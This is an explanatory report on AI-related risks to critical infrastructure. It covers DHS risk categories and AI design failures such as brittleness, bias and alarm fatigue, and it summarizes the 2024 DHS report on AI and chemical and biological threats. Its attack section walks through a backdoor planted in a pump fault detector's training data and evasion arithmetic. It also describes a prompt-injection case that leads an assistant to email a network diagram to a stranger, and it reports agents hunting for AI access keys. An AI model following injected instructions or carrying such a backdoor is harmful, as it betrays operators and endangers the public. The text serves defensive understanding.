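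The speed of an attack also matters because people have to decide how to respond. If an intruder starts at 8 p.m. and has privileged access by 11, a utility whose only computer specialist goes home at 5 will learn about it the next morning. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a Midwestern water utility may have one specialist "covering everything from email to the PLCs", or industrial controllers. Even a well-staffed company can hesitate. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour.

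One remedy is to let software respond to attacks automatically. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that he favors this approach, citing his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. He would still keep people in charge of critical decisions. This matters in operational technology, where software that disconnects pumps after a false alarm would cut off the water supply.

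Defenders also have some advantages. Current frameworks give up stealth for speed, so they produce bursts of activity that monitoring systems can detect. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to access decoys, such as fake servers that no legitimate user would use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, warned that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do.

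*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considers how AI might affect each. Lohn found the field too varied for a single answer. For example, defenders can observe their own networks and design them to be hard to attack, but they have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. He called his assessments preliminary and made them before the 2026 incidents, but his division of defenders by type is still useful. A large bank can have a team on watch around the clock and a small utility can't afford one, so the same AI tools may leave the bank about as safe as before and the utility in much greater danger.

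CISA's statement is therefore sound advice about what to fix, but a poor guide to how urgently a small operator should fix it. Roth recommends that organizations also remove whatever they cannot justify keeping, including open connections, stored passwords and links to vendors. For a utility with one specialist, this may be more realistic than trying to watch everything.

### Data poisoning

According to Hogan Lovells, the DHS guidelines' category of attacks targeting AI systems includes manipulation of algorithms or data, evasion, interruption of service, and model inversion and extraction. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard report for policymakers, explains why ordinary security updates, which correct the programming mistakes behind most intrusions, do not solve the problem. Many attacks on AI exploit the fact that a model learns by extracting patterns from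 data, without any other knowledge of the world.

In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the model's training data, as the intruder did by falsifying the sensor history in the pump-scheduling example. An attacker may also be able to do this without breaking in, by adding false examples to a public dataset that the utility or its vendor uses. A model that has learned the false pattern may act on it months after the attack.

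A *backdoor* is harder to notice. Suppose a utility trains a fault detector on 10,000 records of pump behavior, and an attacker adds 100 more. Each added record shows a faulty pump with the same rare combination of readings, but is labeled "normal". The utility finds nothing wrong when it tests the detector, because the combination never occurs in its clean test records. Later the attacker produces the combination while damaging a pump, and the detector raises no alarm. The utility can remove the backdoor by retraining on verified data if it kept a copy the attacker could not reach.

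### Evasion

*Evasion* leaves the model alone and changes what it sees. Take a simple detector that reads 100 sensors, multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.1 and adds up the results:

score = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)

The detector adds up the readings from 100 sensors, multiplies the total by 0.1, and raises an alarm if the resulting score is above 1.0. During an attack every sensor reads 0.13, so the score is 1.3 and the alarm sounds. If the attacker lowers every reading by 0.05, each change takes only 0.005 off the score, but together they reduce it from 1.3 to 0.8, and the detector raises no alarm while the attack continues.

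The number of inputs makes this possible. With the same weights but only ten sensors, the same change to each reading would lower the score by only 0.05. Changing all 100 readings by 0.03 each is enough to bring the score down to the threshold. An attacker who could alter only one sensor would have to lower its reading by 3.0, which a simple check for impossible values would probably catch.

Ordinary testing can miss the weakness, because an engineer who tested the detector with random noise could reasonably conclude that it was robust. If noise moved each reading up or down by 0.05, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.05. Noise would almost never produce the fall of 0.3 that the attacker needs, but he can produce it easily by pushing every reading in the direction that lowers the score.

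Small, carefully chosen changes across the inputs of a modern AI model can add up in a similar way, although the model is far more complicated than this sum. In the Belfer Center's main example, an attacker uses a few pieces of tape to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, without needing access to the car's computer.

Attackers can also use the method in reverse to cause false alarms. If a harmless event scores 0.7, raising every reading by 0.05 takes the score to 1.2 and sets off an alarm. The Belfer Center lists causing false alarms as a separate aim because, after enough of them, operators stop trusting the system and switch it off. The attacker can then do what the system would have detected.

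### Model inversion and extraction

In *model inversion*, an attacker uses a model's outputs to recover private information. For example, a hospital's model might recommend a drug dose based on a patient's age, weight and genetic marker. An attacker who knows the patient's age, weight and actual dose can enter each possible marker and see which one produces that dose. That marker is probably the patient's. In another version, the attacker keeps adjusting an input until the model's confidence is as high as possible, and the result can resemble a typical training record. An attacker might use model inversion on an electric utility's model, trained on household meter data, to learn when a family is usually away.

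In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training another model to give the same ones. The simple detector above would be easy to copy if it reported its exact score. The attacker could send one query as a baseline, then 100 more that each raise a single input, and work out all 100 weights from the changes in the score. Copying a large model takes far more queries, and the copy is usually imperfect.

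Model extraction causes a loss of intellectual property and makes evasion easier, because the attacker can practice on the copy indefinitely without setting off the real alarm. Operators can slow extraction, but not rule it out, by limiting how many queries each user makes and reporting only whether an alarm has sounded, not the model's score.

### Interruption of service and the AI budget

The simplest way to attack an AI system is to make it unavailable, either by flooding it with requests or by sending a few that take unusually long to process. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* explains that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, groups these attacks with model extraction as "unbounded consumption". All of them depend on a service that doesn't adequately limit what users can request.

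In October 2026, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on attacks that consume an organization's language model tokens. Organizations usually rent these models and pay by the token. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the guidance distinguishes *denial-of-tokens* attacks, which exhaust an organization's supply or trigger its rate limits, from *denial-of-wallet* attacks, which run up its bill.

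Suppose a utility uses 60 million tokens a month and has a quota of 100 million. An attacker writes a script that sends the chatbot on the utility's website 20 requests a minute, each consuming 5,000 tokens. The script uses 6 million tokens an hour and exhausts the month's quota in under 17 hours. If the same account serves an assistant in the control room, the operators lose that assistant too. Without a quota, the service would keep running, but at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a month of the attack would cost the utility $21,600 on top of its usual $300.

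AI agents increase this exposure because they reread earlier material at every step. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 20,000 at the last, or 210,000 in all. Caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, reduces the cost. Rising token use can have an innocent cause, but a sudden increase can also mean that someone is extracting data, so the agencies recommend that organizations send usage data to their security monitoring systems.

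The guidance sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Cyber defense and incident response come first, then core business functions such as compliance, and then routine tasks such as drafting e-mails, which an organization can slow down when tokens run short. Reserving capacity for the top tier costs extra. gHale (2026) reports in *How to Manage SI Tokens* that infrastructure operators should also identify which critical functions depend on AI and keep manual methods ready. These precautions would also help if a vendor's outage, rather than an attack, left the control room without AI.

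### Prompt injection

The summaries of the 2024 guidelines do not list *prompt injection* separately. SC Media's *Understanding cyber resilience in the age of AI* describes it as an attack in which "malicious inputs manipulate AI responses". It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, web page or e-mail, and the model may follow it when processing the text.

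The harm from prompt injection depends on what the system can do. If a utility's assistant only summarizes e-mails, a hidden instruction may produce a false summary. If the assistant can also open files and send messages, the same instruction might make it send a network diagram to a stranger. CISA's May 2026 guidance on AI agents therefore advises against giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Like evasion, prompt injection changes the input and leaves the model intact, so it fits the DHS category of attacks targeting AI systems.

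### How much of this has happened outside the laboratory

Attackers have targeted commercial AI services, but there is much less public evidence about AI that runs infrastructure. In the autumn of 2026, Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for the access keys to commercial AI models, and Amazon concluded with only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. The attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. This resembles a denial-of-wallet attack, but the attackers wanted the computing power, and the owner's bill was a side effect. It also falls into both DHS categories if the key belongs to an infrastructure operator. Amazon could not verify the agents' reported results on other systems.

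Extraction also happens outside research. In September 2026, US agencies drew attention to campaigns by Chinese AI companies to train their models on the answers of leading American ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026). The deepfakes used against cryptocurrency exchanges may count as evasion, if software rather than a person checked the faces. Attackers have also tried to tamper with AI before it reaches its users, and by 2024 they had placed malicious models on Hugging Face.

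None of these cases involved a model that schedules pumps, balances a power grid or doses patients. Press accounts of the August and November 2026 warnings also do not describe poisoning, evasion or inversion of such a model. The Belfer Center named five areas as most immediately exposed to attacks on AI, including content filters, the military and law enforcement, but power and water were not among them.

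The gap has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may have had little reason to target AI, since few operators ran their equipment with it and a controller with a weak password is an easier target than a detector with 100 inputs. Or some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a poisoned forecast looks much like an ordinary error. The first explanation seems more likely for now, though it will weaken as utilities adopt more AI. Utilities will probably face stolen keys and exhausted quotas before poisoning or evasion, because the first two don't require attackers to know anything about how the plant works.

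## Failures in AI design and implementation

An operator's AI can also harm infrastructure without an attacker, and DHS puts all such failures in one category. In this category, Hogan Lovells's summary of the April 2024 guidelines lists supply chain vulnerabilities, inconsistent maintenance, over-reliance and under-reliance on AI, brittleness and statistical bias. Reed's summary lists autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability. Only brittleness appears in both, so DHS probably named more kinds of failure than either summary mentions.

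Autonomy and inscrutability mostly make other failures worse. An autonomous system acts without waiting for approval, so it can stop pumps because of a bad forecast before anyone has checked the forecast. Engineers can't trace how an inscrutable system reached a result, so they may correct one mistake without learning what else the system will get wrong.

### Brittleness

A brittle model works well in conditions like those in its training data but poorly in others, often without warning. Training fits a pattern to past cases, and that pattern may not hold in situations those cases did not cover.

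A hypothetical electric utility uses a model to forecast demand from temperature. The model is trained on records from mild winters, when temperatures stayed between 20 and 50°F and each degree of cold added 50 megawatts of demand. It therefore forecasts 1,000 megawatts more demand at 0°F than at 20°F. But below 20°F, many homes switch on electric backup heaters, and each degree adds 120 megawatts, so the real increase is 2,400. The forecasts are accurate until the coldest night in years, when the temperature falls to 0°F and the utility is 1,400 megawatts short.

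The remedy for AI failures in unfamiliar conditions is to record the range of conditions in the training data, and to hand decisions outside that range to a person or a cautious fixed rule. Checking the range is easy for a single input, such as temperature, but much harder for 50 inputs, because each can be within its usual range while the combination is new. Participants in the Georgetown workshop told Crichton and colleagues that thorough tests can be prohibitively expensive, or even technically impossible, when AI controls physical equipment. Simulations can make up for some of the missing tests.

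Tesla's self-driving feature may be an example of this kind of failure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in 2024 after crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agency has since moved the inquiry to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The alleged failure is that the software did not hand over control when visibility became too poor for it to drive, even though fog is a foreseeable condition.

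### Statistical bias

A biased model is wrong in the same direction for a whole group of cases, usually because its training data misrepresent that group, and more data from the same source will not correct the bias.

Suppose a water utility trains a model on its repair records to predict which pipes will break. Two districts each have 100 breaks a year. In one, water comes up through the pavement, residents call, and the utility records 90 of the breaks. In the other, most leaks drain into sandy soil, and the utility records only 45. The model therefore rates pipes in the first district as twice as likely to break. The utility sends inspectors there, they find more leaks, and the gap in the records widens. The model will still do well when engineers test it on records they held back from training, because those records have the same gap.

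The utility needs a separate measurement to discover the problem. It could compare the water entering each district with the water that customers' meters record, then check the model's errors district by district. It also has to know where its data came from, which DHS has neglected in its own work. When GAO examined how the department managed its AI for cybersecurity, DHS had fully implemented four of 11 key practices and five others to varying degrees. It had not implemented the other two, documenting the sources of the data behind a tool for detecting personal information and assessing whether the data were reliable.

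### Inconsistent maintenance

A model can become less accurate when the equipment around it changes. If a utility replaces worn flow sensors with new ones that read 3% lower, a fault detector trained on the old readings may classify every healthy pump as slightly clogged. If the utility then retrains the detector at one station and forgets another, two identical pumps will get different diagnoses.

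A maintenance crew may not know that a model uses the sensor it is replacing. The utility therefore needs a list of the equipment each model depends on and a rule requiring a new test whenever that equipment changes. Regularly comparing forecasts with what happened will catch slower changes. Vendors' updates also need testing, since a new version may shift an alarm threshold that operators are used to. The utility can try the update on recent data first and keep the old version in case it needs to revert. According to Industrial Cyber, the DHS guidelines note that operators who did not design an AI system may still be responsible for maintaining it and eventually retiring it.

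### Supply chain vulnerabilities

A purchased model can have an unintentional flaw. Its developer made choices that suited the first customers, and the next buyer may not know about them. *Five AI Fails* (2025), by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government, argues that people who reuse an AI product in another field need to know its original purpose, design trade-offs and risks. The developer therefore has to document them.

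A vendor might set its fault detector to ignore borderline readings because its first customers had spare pumps and disliked false alarms. A town with a single pump would want those readings flagged. Crichton and colleagues add that small utilities often run older equipment configured to their own needs, so a model trained on the same machines elsewhere may not work for them.

A utility can contractually require the vendor to disclose such choices. It can also run the product for several months without letting it control anything and compare its output with the operators' decisions. This trial would expose many accidental flaws, but it offers less protection against deliberate tampering because an attacker can design a flaw to stay hidden during tests. The Energy Department treats such tampering as a separate category.

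### Under-reliance and the arithmetic of false alarms

*Under-reliance* means that people disregard an AI system's output when they should act on it. A detector that appears excellent can cause this if the faults it is designed to detect are rare.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, and one reading in 10,000 is a fault. A million readings then contain 100 faults and 999,900 normal readings.

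| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. Each normal reading has only a small chance of causing an alarm, but normal readings outnumber faults by almost 10,000 to one.

If the plant has 100 sensors that each report once a minute, a million readings take about a week, and the control room gets an alarm every minute. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 842 hours a week, the full-time work of 21 people. An operator who checks the first 50 alarms has a 61% chance of finding no fault. He will reasonably conclude that the alarms are a nuisance, and once he stops checking them, he will miss the 99 true alarms too.

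A detector that classifies 99% of readings correctly can still raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If one reading in 10,000 reflects a fault, a device that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly. A buyer should ask what share of alarms will be real at the plant's own fault rate. Crichton and colleagues describe a "compliance culture" among infrastructure operators, who are used to rules that a system either meets or fails. This culture fits poorly with AI, whose output is right only with some probability.

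One remedy is to require a second sensor to agree before the alarm sounds. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 100 per million readings while true alarms fall only to 98, so roughly half of all alarms are real. In practice the gain will be smaller, because heat, vibration or a power dip can disturb both sensors at once.

### Over-reliance on a system that is rarely wrong

*Over-reliance* tends to develop when a system works well. If an AI system that recommends valve settings makes one dangerous error in 10,000 recommendations, an operator who reviews 50 a day will encounter an error about once every 200 working days. For most of a year, she finds nothing, and each check takes time she could spend on something else.

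A better model can make a plant less safe if operators check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose an older model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 recommendations, and operators, who know its faults, catch 95% of them. One in 20,000 recommendations then leads to a dangerous action. A new model makes only one dangerous error in 10,000 recommendations, but operators trust it and catch just 10% of them. About one in 11,000 recommendations now leads to a dangerous action, nearly twice the old rate. These figures are invented, and the new model would still be safer if operators' attention fell less. But a manager can't assume that human review will catch what the model misses.

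Managers therefore need to test operators' attention as well as the model. They can insert harmless errors into the recommendations and record how many the operators catch. They can also have operators write down their own setting before seeing the model's, at least for the most consequential decisions. Both measures take staff time, which reduces the savings that justified using the AI.

### The Fort Totten collision

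Some of the clearest evidence on these failures comes from transportation, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings. In one case, which involved conventional automation rather than AI, a Washington Metrorail train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station on June 22, 2009. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, according to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

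The automatic control system used electrical circuits in the track to detect where trains were. After a crew replaced a part of one circuit on June 17, the circuit began to show its stretch of track as vacant even when occupied. Five days later, a train entered that stretch and disappeared from the system, which sent it a speed command of zero. The train stopped there, while the one behind it continued to receive commands to proceed. The NTSB traced the loss of detection to faulty modules supplied by GRS/Alstom Signaling.

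Metro could have found the fault with a test it had developed for this kind of circuit failure after a near-collision in 2005, but it had not put the test into wide use. Two work crews were at the site in the five days before the crash and would have discovered the problem if they had run the test, according to Tyson's (2010) *Washington Post* report on the investigation.

The control system was also producing about 8,000 alarms a week, or 48 an hour. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*, about 5,000 of these were for track falsely shown as occupied and 3,000 for track falsely shown as vacant. Managers gave the malfunctions low priority. Train drivers didn't report the faulty circuit because sudden drops in their speed commands were common. An NTSB investigator said that controllers were ignoring the alarms because there were so many. The board's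 findings, reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, state that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the impending collision, given the design of the system and the number of alarms.

Unlike the false alarms in the calculation above, many of these alarms probably reflected real malfunctions, though usually harmless ones. They still affected the people in the control room much as false alarms would. Metro's experience suggests that replacing conventional alarms with AI will help only if the AI produces far fewer alarms.

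### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise, which the NTSB investigated, is closer to AI. It steers, brakes and accelerates on certain highways while the driver, hands off the wheel, is supposed to watch the road. The NTSB calls it partial driving automation rather than AI, but the software uses radar and camera data to recognize other vehicles, which fits the broad definition of AI in Executive Order 14110. Although private cars are a marginal case of critical infrastructure, the driver's task is much like that of a control-room operator supervising an automated plant.

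NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford traveling at about 75 mph at night hit a car stopped in the center lane of a highway, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford going 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped car and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of those two cars died. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered away.

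The board defines over-reliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it is not designed for. Both conditions applied. The San Antonio driver was occupied with the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, and probably using her phone. The Fords' collision avoidance systems likely could not handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed at night. In Philadelphia, the software registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away.

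Ford had installed a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset its warning timer. If such a timer allows five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looks down for 4.5 seconds and up for half a second sees the road 10% of the time and never gets a warning. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period. It also criticized Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and permitting hands-free driving in work zones.

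Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026) in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. This is compatible with the board's criticism, because the equipment worked as built and the weakness was in its design. The DHS category covers such a weakness, but an operator who looked only for broken parts would miss it.

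Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise makes driving more dangerous overall, especially when one of the drivers was drunk and speeding. According to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that drivers who use such systems are much more likely than others to look at phones or screens. She called the systems conveniences rather than safety features.

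Reliable counts of AI failures are hard to get because people can overlook AI's part in an accident or wrongly assume it. Ford's cars did not automatically transmit direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag deploying, and the NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete. First reports can also wrongly blame the software. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but Condon reports that, according to the NTSB, he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

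### Whether one category is enough

The category is very broad. Suppose a utility's fault detector gives no warning while an old pump breaks down. The training data may have come mostly from newer pumps, nobody may have retested the detector after a crew replaced the sensors, or the vendor's software may have discarded unusually high readings as errors without the utility's knowledge. Operators in the control room would see the same missed warning in each case, and DHS puts all three causes in this category.

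Failures in AI design and implementation can need very different repairs. Suppose a utility uses an AI detector to monitor a pump. If the detector's dataset is biased because it has too few records from old pumps, an analyst can collect more. If an update was neglected, the maintenance supervisor needs to handle it. If a hidden filter keeps high readings from reaching the detector, retraining the detector won't help. Only the vendor can remove the filter, and until it does, the utility needs another way to monitor the pump. A manager who knows only that a failure belongs to this category can stop looking for an intruder and examine the utility's own decisions, but she still doesn't know which decision to change. The likelihood of the category is also difficult to estimate because it contains such different events.

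There are still good reasons to keep the category broad. Real failures seldom have a single cause. Fort Totten involved a supplier's faulty modules, a test that crews didn't use and alarms that controllers had learned to ignore, so narrower categories would have required counting the accident three times or picking one cause arbitrarily. Causes also take time to establish. The NTSB needed about a year for Fort Totten and two for the BlueCruise crashes, and an operator who had to name the exact cause before filing a report might not file one. Reporting is already weak. Crichton and colleagues found that channels for sharing information about cyber incidents are well established, but that it is unclear whether or how to share information about AI failures that involve no cyberattack.

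Some precautions work whatever the cause, such as a rule that an operator takes over the pumps when a tank empties too fast. A closed list of causes could also have no category for a failure nobody has seen before, such as an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

The broad category is therefore useful for reporting and for comparing sectors, but operators need the subtypes to make repairs. A utility could record both in its incident log, with one field for the DHS category and another that can list several suspected causes and name a person responsible for each. The second field should stay open to correction because the first explanation may be wrong, as it was in Katy.

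## The 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

The DHS infrastructure categories cover risks to systems that people depend on, such as a water supply. Executive Order 14110 also asked the department to study how AI could help people develop or counter CBRN weapons. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD Office), which Congress had established in December 2018, handled the study. GAO describes the office's mission as planning for, detecting, deterring and responding to CBRN threats. In practice, the office mostly gave equipment, training and information to federal, state and local partners.

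### How the office prepared the report

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, told Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff spoke to every major developer of large language models, and to foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then circulated their findings repeatedly among federal agencies. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas also credited the Department of Energy and outside organizations that evaluate AI models, according to MeriTalk. The office was at risk of closing during this work because Congress had not yet extended its authorization.

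Such consultations are a good way to learn how AI companies handle dangerous requests, but they are less useful for learning how much AI would help an attacker. Press accounts describe no experiment by the office to measure that, so its judgments about what AI could do in 2024 are probably summaries of expert opinion.

DHS announced the report on April 29, 2024, and issued a fact sheet, but did not publish the full 24-page report until late June. MeriTalk dates the release to Friday, June 21, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives Monday, June 24. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the release followed "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers".

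### Why it concentrates on chemical and biological threats

The President had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the office wrote mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Callahan explained why in an interview with Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology than in nuclear work, and some models had already been trained on chemical and biological information from the public internet. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main expertise in nuclear and radiological weapons, was also writing a separate classified report on those.

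The emphasis therefore reflects a judgment about timing. Callahan described every attack of this kind as "low probability, but high impact", and she did not claim that a biological attack would be worse than a nuclear one. In the terms of federal risk assessment, the office was describing how AI might change the likelihood of an attack, though it did not quantify the change.

### From an idea to a weapon

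The office's central finding was that AI lowers barriers for everyone, including people who want to do harm. A language model can gather and explain scientific material that a beginner would struggle to find or understand. Models trained on data about molecules or genetic sequences help scientists design new compounds and predict how proteins and toxins interact. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that the office also found serious weaknesses in some of these models, including high failure rates and confabulations (false statements presented as fact). The office expected further development to improve their accuracy, but AI experts told Axios that some of the errors might be hard to remove.

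A trained chemist may notice that a model's answer makes no sense, but a beginner will probably follow it and fail without knowing why. This is one reason wider access to knowledge may not increase dangerous ability by the same amount.

Knowledge is only part of the task. "The physical creation of these threats remains hard," Callahan told Nover, and there are many steps between having an idea and carrying it out. The office's approach, which she called *pathway defeat*, was to find the points where someone can stop an attacker and build obstacles there. Laboratory access was the most important of these points. The office warned, however, that *cloud labs* could weaken this obstacle. Customers send these labs instructions over the internet, and automated equipment does the experiment. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports the office's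 concern that someone could use such a facility to develop parts of a weapon secretly.

The calculation below uses invented percentages to show why the office worried about AI and laboratories together. It assumes that an attacker has to succeed at four separate steps.

| | Knowledge | Materials | Laboratory work | Delivery | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
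| AI helps with knowledge | 80% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 1,250 |
| A cloud lab also does the experiments | 80% | 10% | 20% | 20% | about 1 in 310 |
| Suppliers also check their customers | 80% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 1 in 625 |

In this example, AI makes success four times as likely, but the chance remains small because the other steps are still hard. A cloud lab quadruples the chance again. A check on materials then halves it, even though the check doesn't change the AI model.

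In practice, the steps are not independent. Someone skilled enough to do the laboratory work usually has the knowledge already, so AI adds little. A beginner who gains the knowledge may still have almost no chance of doing the laboratory work. Multiplying the probabilities therefore probably overstates the effect of a chatbot alone. It also leaves out the number of people who try, which could rise if AI made the project look easier than it is.

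Cloud labs can make an attack easier or harder, depending on whether their operators check what customers are doing. Unlike a person working alone in a rented room, a cloud lab's customer needs an operator, who can refuse the request. The customer account and the record of every instruction also give someone a chance to notice a problem.

### Gaps in the rules and uneven testing

The office found "known limitations" in US rules on biological and chemical security and in their enforcement. It warned that these limitations, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. One gap opened in July 2023, when Congress let the department's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire. CISA had overseen security at high-risk chemical sites under those standards, and Callahan told Nover that it "would be great" to have them back.

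FedScoop quotes the report as saying that no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" covered AI research and development. Several agencies each had authority over a part, which made it harder to share information. The office thought that existing laws on export controls, intellectual property and foreign investment could partly fill this gap. Callahan said the government had no unified approach but could attack a problem from several directions.

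AI developers had begun to test their own models for dangerous answers. In 2023 the largest companies had promised the White House that they would give special attention to high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological threats. Callahan told Washington AI Network that some had since hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary safety teams, and some asked the government to examine their models. She told FedScoop that developers "all want to do a good job" but are "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

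Two companies could therefore both report that a model had passed and mean different things. A general safety team may block an answer that merely sounds alarming and miss one that would solve a real difficulty for an attacker, whereas a chemist can tell them apart.

### AI as a defense

The office also found that AI could have many benefits, such as helping officials watch for outbreaks, diagnose disease and recognize the signs of an attack before it happened. Axios also lists tracing a chemical or biological agent to its source and monitoring whether countries comply with international weapons agreements. AI was already used to screen passengers and cargo. CDO Magazine reports that the office urged agencies and companies to use AI to design and test protective equipment, vaccines and synthetic antibodies.

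Callahan told Nover that the CWMD Office was itself using AI to refine its detection algorithms and to search published material for hints of a biological threat.

False alarms are a greater problem in detecting biological attacks than in detecting pump faults, because the attacks are far rarer. An AI system that scans hospital reports across the country would need an extremely low false alarm rate, or a cheap second test, before officials could act on its alerts. The case for vaccines and protective equipment is simpler, since a better vaccine would also help in a natural outbreak.

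### Keeping data, tools and model weights out of reach

The office's recommendations follow the steps an attacker would take, starting with a model's training data. The office recommended criteria for excluding or protecting sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, in public databases that could be used to train AI. It also suggested additional credentials for users of high-risk scientific databases. A model that was not trained on such data should be worse at reproducing or extending it, and users cannot prompt the model to reveal data it did not learn.

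This works best for data that scientists have not published yet. Callahan acknowledged that models had already absorbed some chemical and biological information, and nobody can take back the copies of a public database. Restrictions also hinder the defensive research that the office wanted to encourage, because a scientist designing a vaccine may need the same data. Credentials are a reasonable compromise, as long as checking them takes days rather than months.

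The office also recommended "granular release practices" for a model's source code and *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behavior. Under these practices, a developer gives up control in stages. It might first let a few vetted scientists use a biological model through a website, then open the website to more people, and publish the weights only if nothing worrying has come up. While the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can refuse a request, close an account or add a safeguard. Once anyone can download the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

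Open publication has strong defenders because it lets small companies and academics study and build on a model without a large company's permission. Axios presented the report as part of that debate, but Callahan told Nover that open models had not been the report's focus and that she cared more about what data a model contained. Concerns about a model's data are hard to separate from the question of how it is released, because a closed model that contains dangerous information can still refuse requests for it, while the safety of an open model depends much more on that information being absent.

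Staged release also fails if someone steals the model's weights. The office therefore recommended protection against theft, leaks and reverse engineering by states and other groups, including programs against insider threats. It also wanted stricter access standards for specialized tools that design biological or chemical compounds. These suggestions overlap with ordinary cybersecurity, and according to MeriTalk, the office cited as a model CISA's "Secure by Design" initiative, which urges software makers to build security into a product from the start.

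### Testing before release

The office also proposed a standard framework for third-party evaluation of models before release. The evaluators would include *red teams*, which try to provoke harmful behavior in order to expose it. Developers would report hazards discovered later. The government would help by writing sets of questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Outside testers have less reason than the developer to overlook a problem that would delay a product, and shared thresholds would make companies' results comparable.

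FedScoop found it unclear what the thresholds would entail, and they are difficult to set. Repeating a textbook gives an attacker nothing new, so a useful test has to compare a model's answers with what a person could find without it. Testers also need to know which details matter, and some of that knowledge is classified. The office therefore suggested that the government train evaluators and red teams on specific threats, if they pass background checks or hold security clearances. A small academic group might be unable to meet that condition.

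Callahan wanted to give companies guidelines, baselines and codes of conduct for testing their own models, rather than have federal employees red-team them. She drew on her experience of online advertising in the early 2000s, when advertisers made voluntary promises about privacy, each company interpreted them in its own way, and the result was "a race to the bottom". She concluded that AI developers needed common standards early.

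By her own account, the advertising promises in her comparison also lacked a real enforcement mechanism, and better standards would not have supplied one. She said that a company that broke its public commitments might face legal consequences, but she and Mayorkas preferred to see what guidance and existing law could do before asking for new regulation. That was a defensible choice in mid-2024, when she believed that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, but it depends on someone noticing when that changes.

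### Reports, customers and the laboratory door

People inside a laboratory or a supply company will be the first to notice some dangers. The office recommended *safe harbor* reporting, which protects people who disclose a problem from being punished for it. Callahan told Nover that a laboratory worker or salesperson might notice a request that seems suspicious, or a researcher might realize that an experiment has inadvertently created a new threat. Without protection, the researcher has a strong reason to say nothing. Callahan acknowledged that a promise not to bring civil or criminal charges might require new rules.

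A safe harbor has to be narrow enough that a malicious person can't use it as an escape after being caught. It also works only if whoever receives the report knows what to do with it.

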